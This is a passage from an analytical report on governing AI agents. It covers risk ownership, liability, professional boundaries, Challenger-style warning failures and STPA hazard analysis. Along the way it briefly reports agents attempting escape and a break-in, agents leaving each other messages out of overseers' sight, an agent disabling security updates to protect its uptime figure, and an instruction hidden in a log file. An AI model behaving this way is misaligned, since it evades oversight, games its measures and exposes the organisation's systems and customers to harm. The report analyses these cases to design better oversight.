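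Part of the paper comes from the jobs website Seek, which argues that deploying an agent is a form of delegation and that companies should govern it as they would anyone acting on their behalf. Seek is considering whether staff should have to demonstrate their ability before they supervise more powerful agents. Such a requirement would address the skill an owner needs, which most advice on accountability neglects. Seek admits that the task is difficult, because one agent's work may involve more kinds of expertise than any single supervisor has.

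The Governance Institute treats "goal drift", in which an agent puts speed or efficiency ahead of other things the organisation values, as a failure of governance rather than a technical fault. It argues that companies define and reward efficiency more precisely than fairness or quality, and an agent then pursues whatever they measure. This explanation fits the uptime agent well but understates the responsibility of model developers. Anthropic's incidents suggested that some models are more likely than others to stop before doing harm, so better objectives are probably only part of the remedy.

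### A purchasing agent that overspends

Suppose an Australian manufacturer buys a purchasing agent from a software supplier, which built it on a large AI developer's model. The purchasing manager tells the agent never to let the factory run out of parts and allows it to place orders of up to A$10,000 without approval. The factory normally spends A$190,000 a month on parts. In its first month, the agent places 60 orders of A$9,500 each for different parts, A$570,000 in total, and fills the warehouse with stock the factory won't need for years.

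IMDA gives a similar example, but its agent orders too much because it hallucinated an inventory figure. Here the agent's figures are correct, it has followed its instruction and stayed within its permissions, and no attacker is involved.

The companies that sold the parts will expect payment. According to the Governance Institute, Australian law does not invalidate a transaction solely because no human took part, but it is unsettled how far a company is bound when its agent exceeds its instructions. This agent stayed within its instructions, so the manufacturer would struggle to argue that the orders were unauthorised. The manufacturer also could not easily blame the agent as it might blame a rogue employee, because Australian courts are likely to treat an agent as part of the company's own IT systems.

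The purchasing manager is the most likely risk owner inside the company, because the manager wrote the instruction, set the limit and can switch the agent off. But suppose the manager may commit only A$250,000 a month. IMDA advises that nobody should be able to give an agent greater permissions than their own. Each A$9,500 order is within the manager's authority, but the agent has no monthly cap, so its orders could together exceed A$250,000. Whoever approved the deployment should have noticed this and shares the responsibility.

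The CISO would probably see nothing wrong. The agent used valid credentials, no data leaked, and every order was genuine and accurately recorded. Once somebody complained, the CISO could cut off the agent's access in minutes, but the complaint would more likely come from finance when the bills arrived, or from the warehouse when it ran out of space.

The company's choice of limit made a large difference. IMDA lists approval for payments above a set amount as an example of human oversight, but all 60 orders were below the company's limit. IMDA also suggests requiring approval for unusual behaviour. If the agent had needed permission to spend more than A$380,000 in a month, twice the normal total, it would have had to stop after 40 orders. Stopping there would have prevented A$190,000 of the overspending. The manager might still have approved the 41st order, but a person would at least have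 looked at the total.

The software supplier could have built in such a limit or warned customers to set one. Whether it must pay for doing neither depends on the contract. IMDA tells companies to settle obligations such as security, data protection and performance guarantees in advance. But a guarantee that the agent will obey its spending limits would not help the manufacturer here, because the agent did obey them. The manufacturer would have needed a guarantee about the result, such as never holding more than three months' stock.

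Even a supplier that accepted fault might not cover the full loss, since software contracts often cap liability. If the manufacturer sells its A$380,000 of surplus parts back at half price, it loses A$190,000. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at A$50,000, the manufacturer still bears A$140,000.

The model's developer is even harder to hold accountable. The manufacturer probably has no contract with the developer, and would have to show that the model was defective rather than badly instructed. The Governance Institute lists misalignment among the risks that model providers introduce, but says that the organisation deploying an agent bears "primary legal liability regardless of where risk arises". It cautions elsewhere that courts have not fully tested the question. Being primarily liable also doesn't give the manufacturer the power to have the model retrained.

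Insurance may not cover the loss either. Policies vary, but crime insurance usually requires theft or fraud, cyber insurance a security failure or system outage, and liability insurance a claim from somebody else. The manufacturer has bought real parts, at a fair price, through an account that was allowed to buy them. The Governance Institute advises boards to ask whether their insurance covers claims involving AI agents and whether vendor contracts allocate the risk properly. They need to ask before the first order, because the loss will stay in the purchasing department's budget unless a policy covers authorised but unwise purchases.

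## Whether vocabulary causes the gap, and what could close it

A better definition of AI safety would have done little for the manufacturer whose purchasing agent overfilled the warehouse. Nobody there was watching the total, so nobody disagreed about what kind of problem it was. In other cases the label did matter. Google's bounty rules direct reports of "alignment issues" to a feedback button. OpenAI's responders treated their agents' escape attempts as a software flaw, so they repaired the software and let the agents continue.

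Confusing words may therefore leave some risks without an owner. They may also be a symptom of other problems, such as rivalry between experts, the number of people involved, how warnings travel through an organisation, or the cost of slowing a product down. New definitions would do little about most of these other problems.

### Experts and the edges of their fields

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists describe science when money or authority is at stake. One example is a 1982 report by a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences. The Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was exploiting American research, so it wanted tighter control over what scientists published. The panel answered that basic research in universities had contributed very little to Soviet military strength, so the government should not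 restrict it. It also argued that American technological leadership depended on such research, and hinted that the government should pay for more of it.

The panel drew a sharp line between basic and applied science when it wanted freedom from control, and blurred that line when it wanted funds. Gieryn calls this boundary work. He doesn't accuse the panel of bad faith, since both statements can be true. A profession can use boundary work to expand into a rival's territory, shut rivals out or protect its independence. When it is used to protect independence, boundary work "exempts members from responsibility for consequences of their work".

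Abbott argues in *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986) that competition for work is the determining fact in the history of professions. Abbott studied complaints about unqualified people doing legal work in England and two American states, and found that English lawyers were competing mainly with the state and American lawyers with corporations. In a later book, Abbott argued that abstract knowledge lets a profession take over new problems. *The professions as an object of study* (Understanding Society, 2008) quotes the example of medicine, which has taken over alcoholism, obesity and hyperactivity in children. A security specialist can take over specification gaming in much the same way, by describing it as a threat to integrity or availability.

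Together, these theories predict that experts will claim responsibility for misaligned behaviour when it brings budgets and recognition, and avoid it when it brings blame or tedious work. The events of 2026 partly fit this prediction. Cybersecurity agencies included misaligned agents in their guidance, while most security bounty programmes did not cover them. The theories fit OpenAI's incident less well, because nothing in the public account suggests that its security and alignment staff were competing for the problem or trying to avoid it.

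They also do little to help a company predict who will end up in charge of its agents. According to a review of Abbott's book, *The system of professions*, the model can suggest where professions will fight but not which will win. The American lawyers' experience suggests that the security team's main rival could instead be a business unit that would rather run the agent itself.

### Many hands

The "problem of many hands" comes from Thompson's 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. The problem is that so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Braham and van Hees separate two situations that the phrase covers: a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, and fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it.

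The unpatched server is an example of fragmentation. The manager, the engineers and the model's developer could each honestly admit to part of what went wrong without owning all of it.

If many hands are the main cause, ownership should get harder to assign as more people and companies contribute, whatever words they use. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular over internet access fits this well. The warning that OpenAI's staff missed in May fits less well, because everyone involved worked for one company and a single team had seen the messages.

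### Warnings that lose their force

Diane Vaughan's work on the space shuttle explains the May warning better. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that in January 1986, engineers at the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets advised against launching below 53°F, because cold threatened the rubber seals called O-rings. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. It was 36°F at lift-off, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

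Vaughan found in the records that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures, although she had expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, but the shuttle kept returning and the engineers' repairs seemed to work, so NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure hides the seriousness of a problem from the people who oversee it. Nobody at NASA concealed the O-ring damage. A four-level review examined the risks before every launch, but each level depended on the analysis the project engineers sent up. NASA's internal safety staff relied on the agency for funding and could not run independent tests. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected only at long intervals.

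This is good evidence that a shared vocabulary is not enough. NASA's engineers and managers spoke the same technical language, and a burnt seal was clearly a matter for safety rather than security. The label that mattered was "acceptable", which describes how serious a problem is rather than who owns it.

OpenAI's three warnings before the break-in followed a similar course. A hacking test, like an experimental spacecraft, produces so many oddities that a dangerous one can look routine. But the O-ring problem was common knowledge at NASA, whereas OpenAI's leaders had not heard about the agents' messages, so OpenAI also had an ordinary failure of communication. OpenAI also had only about six weeks to get used to its problem, compared with years at NASA.

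### The cost of having an owner

A risk owner with the power to stop a product will sometimes stop it, so a company that earns money from the product may be content to leave that power vague.

Vaughan's account of NASA suggests a more precise version of this explanation. NASA grounded the shuttle for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but its schedule left no time for a thorough study of ambiguous problems that the vehicle seemed to tolerate. A laboratory under the same pressure would stop work after a break-in, but not because its agents had left each other odd messages, and this is how OpenAI behaved.

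The law can add to the incentive. Qi and colleagues explain, with caveats, that in the United States a company that built no guardrails could be liable for the harm its model does. If the company followed best practice and a user deliberately bypassed its guardrails, a court might decide that the user's act broke the link between the company and the harm. A company would then save money by describing a failure as an attack. There is no public evidence that a developer has chosen its words for this reason, but the incentive is strong enough that outsiders should check such descriptions.

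If cost is the main cause, we would expect someone to take ownership of a risk once neglecting it becomes expensive. That fits Anthropic's severity scale, which covers jailbreaks but not agents deleting databases unprompted.

| If the main cause is | Unowned risks should cluster | Adopting one word for safety and security should |
|---|---|---|
| Experts defending their fields | Where two specialisms meet | Help, at least until experts find a new line to draw |
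| Many hands | Where many people or companies contribute | Change little |
| Structural secrecy | Where overseers depend on other people's reports | Change little |
| The cost of stopping | Where the harm is ambiguous or falls on outsiders | Change little |

### China's single word

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, as does Russian (*bezopasnost*). Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, say they have to choose between the two English words case by case when they translate *anquan*. If having two words keeps English-speaking specialists apart, Chinese specialists should work together more.

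TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, also wrote the country's main statement on AI risk, the *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). Its official English title uses "safety", although the committee's field is cybersecurity. The framework listed AI escaping human control under ethical risks, alongside discrimination.

The second version of TC260's AI safety framework followed in September 2025. According to MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025), the national network emergency response centre led the drafting, guided by the internet regulator. China Daily (2025), a state newspaper, reports that this version has a new principle on preventing loss of control. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) also found growing concern about loss of control, alongside the Communist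 Party's unwavering attention to what information AI produces.

A Chinese standard for generative AI is even broader. In CSET's translation, it lists more than 30 risks, including algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and wrong answers about China's political system. It also requires an assessment of the supply chain for a model's hardware. An American company would probably divide responsibility for all of this among four or five departments.

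However, a long list of risks does not guarantee equal attention to each. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports that violations of "core socialist values" come first among 31 risks, and that developers must update their test questions at least once a month. A company that spends its effort checking political answers may have little left for the risks from agents.

The single word does coincide with one broad document, but it has not given AI risk a single owner. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* describes a major party meeting in 2024 that classed AI safety with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. By early 2025, *AI Safety in China #19* reported that AI safety appeared in plans for public safety, emergencies and technical standards, which involve different officials. The framework gives advice to developers, service providers and users, so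 each company still has to decide which person is responsible.

Chinese engineers also distinguish the two senses of *anquan* when their work requires it. They call protection against dangerous equipment failures *gongneng anquan* (functional safety) and protection against hackers *wangluo anquan* (network security). TC260 handles network security, and a separate committee, TC124, handles the functional safety of industrial controls. German also has one word for both, *Sicherheit*, so engineers who need the distinction borrow "safety" and "security" from English.

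China is only one case, and it differs from the United States and Britain in much more than vocabulary. TC260's leading role may owe more to the power of the internet regulator than to vocabulary. No one has published a comparison of who can stop an AI agent in Chinese and American companies. The evidence is therefore thin, but it counts against the idea that a common word would be enough to close the gap.

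### Factories with two standards

Factories, refineries and power stations are the reverse case, with separate words, specialists and standards for safety and security. The international standard IEC 61508 covers functional safety systems, such as one that shuts down a reactor when the pressure rises too high. IEC 62443 covers the cybersecurity of industrial control systems.

Under IEC 61508, a shutdown system rated at safety integrity level 3 must fail less than once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it. Under IEC 62443, engineers instead rate a system by the skill and resources of the attacker it can withstand, and no formula converts one rating into the other.

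The specialists' advice can also conflict. A safety engineer wants to test a controller thoroughly and then leave it alone, while a security engineer wants to patch it as soon as somebody finds a flaw. Safety and security conflicted in aviation, where Qi and colleagues note that they also have separate systems of governance. Airlines reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out. In 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

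Industrial safety and security engineers have had strong reasons to work together since 2017, when attackers planted malware called Triton in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The controllers shut the plant down in June, and staff blamed a mechanical fault. They called in investigators only after a second shutdown in August. The attackers could reprogram a controller because someone had left its physical key switch in the programming position. A safety engineer would see that switch as a maintenance setting, but it also protected the controller from unauthorized reprogramming.

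Standards bodies have linked safety and security without merging them. IEC 61511, a functional safety standard for refineries and similar plants, has required a security assessment of safety systems since 2016. IEC TR 63069, a technical report from 2019, advises engineers on how to coordinate the two.

The separate vocabularies do less damage in a refinery than they might because one company, the operator, has to prevent an explosion whether a valve sticks or a hacker holds it open. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, whose main concern is accidents, also inspects the cybersecurity of controls at major hazard sites. An AI agent often has no equivalent operator. Its developer can change the model, its supplier the software and its customer the instructions, but none of them controls all three.

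### Sharper definitions

The simplest remedy is to define each term more narrowly and use it consistently. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, argues for this by comparison with the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects people from physical harm at work. The agency would struggle if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs, check that products are safe and reduce carbon emissions. Albergotti fears that "AI safety" is coming to cover a similarly wide range of problems. The mandate of the American AI Safety Institute, then new, ran from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, and no single body has the capacity for all of that. Combining bioweapons with the ethnic diversity of generated images would also make bioweapons, the less political subject, more politically contentious.

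Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that safety had always been a broad term and that others were now trying to narrow it. On this account, American policy already covered consumer fraud, young people's mental health and the surveillance of workers, while Britain's institute had restricted "safety" to technical questions about future systems.

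Nelson has a fair point about policy, but Albergotti's worry about capacity depends on whether one body has to do everything the word covers, not on who used the word first. A government can define safety broadly and still give bias to one agency and bioweapons to another. Britain took bias out of its institute's remit but didn't give it to a central team of comparable strength. Albergotti's political warning has held up better. In 2025 the United States removed "safety" from its institute's name, and the announcement of the new remit left out discrimination.

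Clear definitions are most useful when two kinds of problem need different treatment. Qi and colleagues give the example of nuclear cooperation, in which American officials could often share safety techniques with other countries, but sharing security techniques might have revealed weaknesses in their own systems. The officials therefore needed to tell the two apart. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has tried to make "loss of control" similarly practical by dividing it into deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

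The main objection is that someone still has to apply the definition, often at night and with incomplete information. The unpatched server was a safety problem or a security problem depending on where an analyst drew the boundary of the system, and Gieryn's work suggests that analysts will draw it where it suits them. A partial answer is to define actions instead of subjects. An engineer can recognise that an agent has used a password nobody gave it, without deciding whether that is a security or an alignment matter. The triggers in OpenAI's planned misalignment protocol are of this kind, and would at least get the event reported.

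### Putting everything under security

The case for this remedy is that a security team can contain an agent without first knowing why it misbehaved. Gekker and colleagues argue that companies must constrain agents through their architecture and institutions as well as through safeguards in the model. The experts they consulted ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among priorities for AI security. They ranked a risk management framework for agents fourth in cost-effectiveness and research on how an AI system might attack its host computers fifth. A company could start on much of this work without settling any argument about terminology.

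The difficulty is that a security team may overlook harms it doesn't recognise, such as the purchasing agent's overspending. Qi and colleagues warn that combining safety and security can leave one of them neglected. A team focused on determined attackers may pass over a cheap measure that would prevent many accidents, because an attacker could get around it. They found the opposite imbalance in Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 model, where "safety" appears 299 times and "security" only five, never in a discussion of AI security. China's experience suggests a further risk, that whoever controls the combined category also sets its priorities.

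Supporters can reply that security should be the first to respond but not the only one. The CISO's staff would contain any misbehaving agent, whatever the cause, and then pass the case to someone who can change its instructions or its training. This is a good arrangement, probably the best most companies could put in place this year, but it works only if the company has such a person and that person has agreed to take these cases.

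### A hazard analysis of the server

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which analysts identify the harm first and its causes later. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. In 2014, William Young and Leveson proposed using STPA for security as well. An analyst could apply it to the uptime agent in five steps.

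1. **Name the losses.** Someone steals customers' data, or customers cannot use the service.
2. **Name the hazard.** The server runs for more than a day with a known flaw and no patch.
3. **Draw who controls what.** The manager instructs the agent, and the agent controls the update settings. The manager receives a weekly uptime figure. Nobody receives a report on missing patches.
4. **List the commands that could be unsafe.** STPA has four types, shown in the table.
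5. **Ask what could lead to each one.** The agent might be protecting its uptime figure. An attacker might have hidden an instruction in a log file, an engineer might have written a faulty script, or the agent might have misread the server's status.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example from the server |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The agent fails to install an update that has arrived |
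| The controller gives it at the wrong moment for safety | The agent switches updates off while a known flaw is open |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent postpones the restart until attackers are already using the flaw |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent pauses updates for a busy hour and leaves them paused for a month |

Four specialists would normally handle the causes in the last step, but the same two controls address all four causes. The update service blocks any pause longer than 24 hours unless a person approves it, and a separate monitor alerts the manager and the CISO when a patch is a day late. Nobody has to first work out whether the agent was misaligned, hijacked or badly configured.

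The method also applies to the manager, whose command to maximise uptime was unsafe because it left no time for restarts. A target of 99.99% uptime over a 30-day month would allow 4.32 minutes offline, enough for one four-minute restart. This small change would remove much of the agent's reason to interfere.

STPA takes time, so a company with 500 agents cannot study each one this way. Its results also depend on who draws the diagram, and an analyst who never thinks of missing patches will not find the hazard. The method gives no probability of failure, so it doesn't show which hazards deserve money first. No one can list in advance every command a capable agent might invent. OpenAI's engineers, for example, would have had to imagine agents leaving one another messages on an internal service.

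Leveson's supporters can answer that a company should start with agents whose mistakes are hard to reverse and limit what those agents can access, which also limits the commands they can invent.

The diagram of the server could also help people from different professions work together. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, contrasts research that treats professional boundaries as barriers with work by Susan Leigh Star and colleagues, who found that a shared object of study can connect people on either side. A security engineer would look at the agent's permissions, an alignment researcher at its goal and the manager at the target, and all three could see that nobody was receiving reports on patches. Somebody with authority would still have to order the change.

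### One owner with the power to stop

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, returned to the problem of many hands. After a disaster, it is often too late to find one person whose fault matches the harm. Even trying can be politically impossible. The commission on the attacks of 11 September declined to judge individuals, and one of its co-chairs later said that listing culprits would have broken up the commission. Thompson instead proposes appointing people in advance to oversee how an organisation works and to correct its faults or recommend changes. If they neglect that duty, it is clear whom to hold responsible, however many others contributed to the disaster.

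Thompson's overseers need both independence and knowledge, which are hard to combine. People learn how an organisation works by spending years inside it and making friends there, and both make them less independent. For AI agents, a company could split these requirements between two roles, as the EU code does by pairing an owner with an independent monitor.

One objection is that a company will appoint a scapegoat. NASA came close to doing so after Challenger. The presidential commission recommended an independent office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but let each of its centres keep its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director and got its money from the activities it was supposed to check. Vaughan describes how the same pattern of accepting damage, this time from foam insulation, led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia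 in 2003.

An owner therefore needs a written power to stop the agent, a budget that the product's managers cannot cut, and information that doesn't pass through those managers first. These conditions address the problem of many hands and structural secrecy. They do less about cost, since the executives who want the product released may also decide whether to grant them. Liability, regulation or an angry customer may have to give those executives a reason to do so.

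Even a well-equipped owner cannot handle every part of an incident, so the case must sometimes move between people. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, compares NASA with American air traffic control, which has also been short of money for decades but has mostly kept its passengers safe. Controllers divide the sky among themselves, as specialists divide AI risk, but strict rules require the next controller to accept an aircraft before it crosses into their area.

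A company could apply the same rule to its agents. After switching the server's updates back on, a security analyst would keep the case open and the agent off until a named person accepted responsibility for correcting the agent's behaviour. The rule would not have prevented OpenAI's misjudgement in June, but it might have helped in July, when nobody took charge of the agents.

A customer's security team may have nobody at the model's developer to pass a case to, whereas air traffic controllers know who is responsible for the next sector of airspace. The purchase contract could require the developer to name a contact before the customer switches the agent on.
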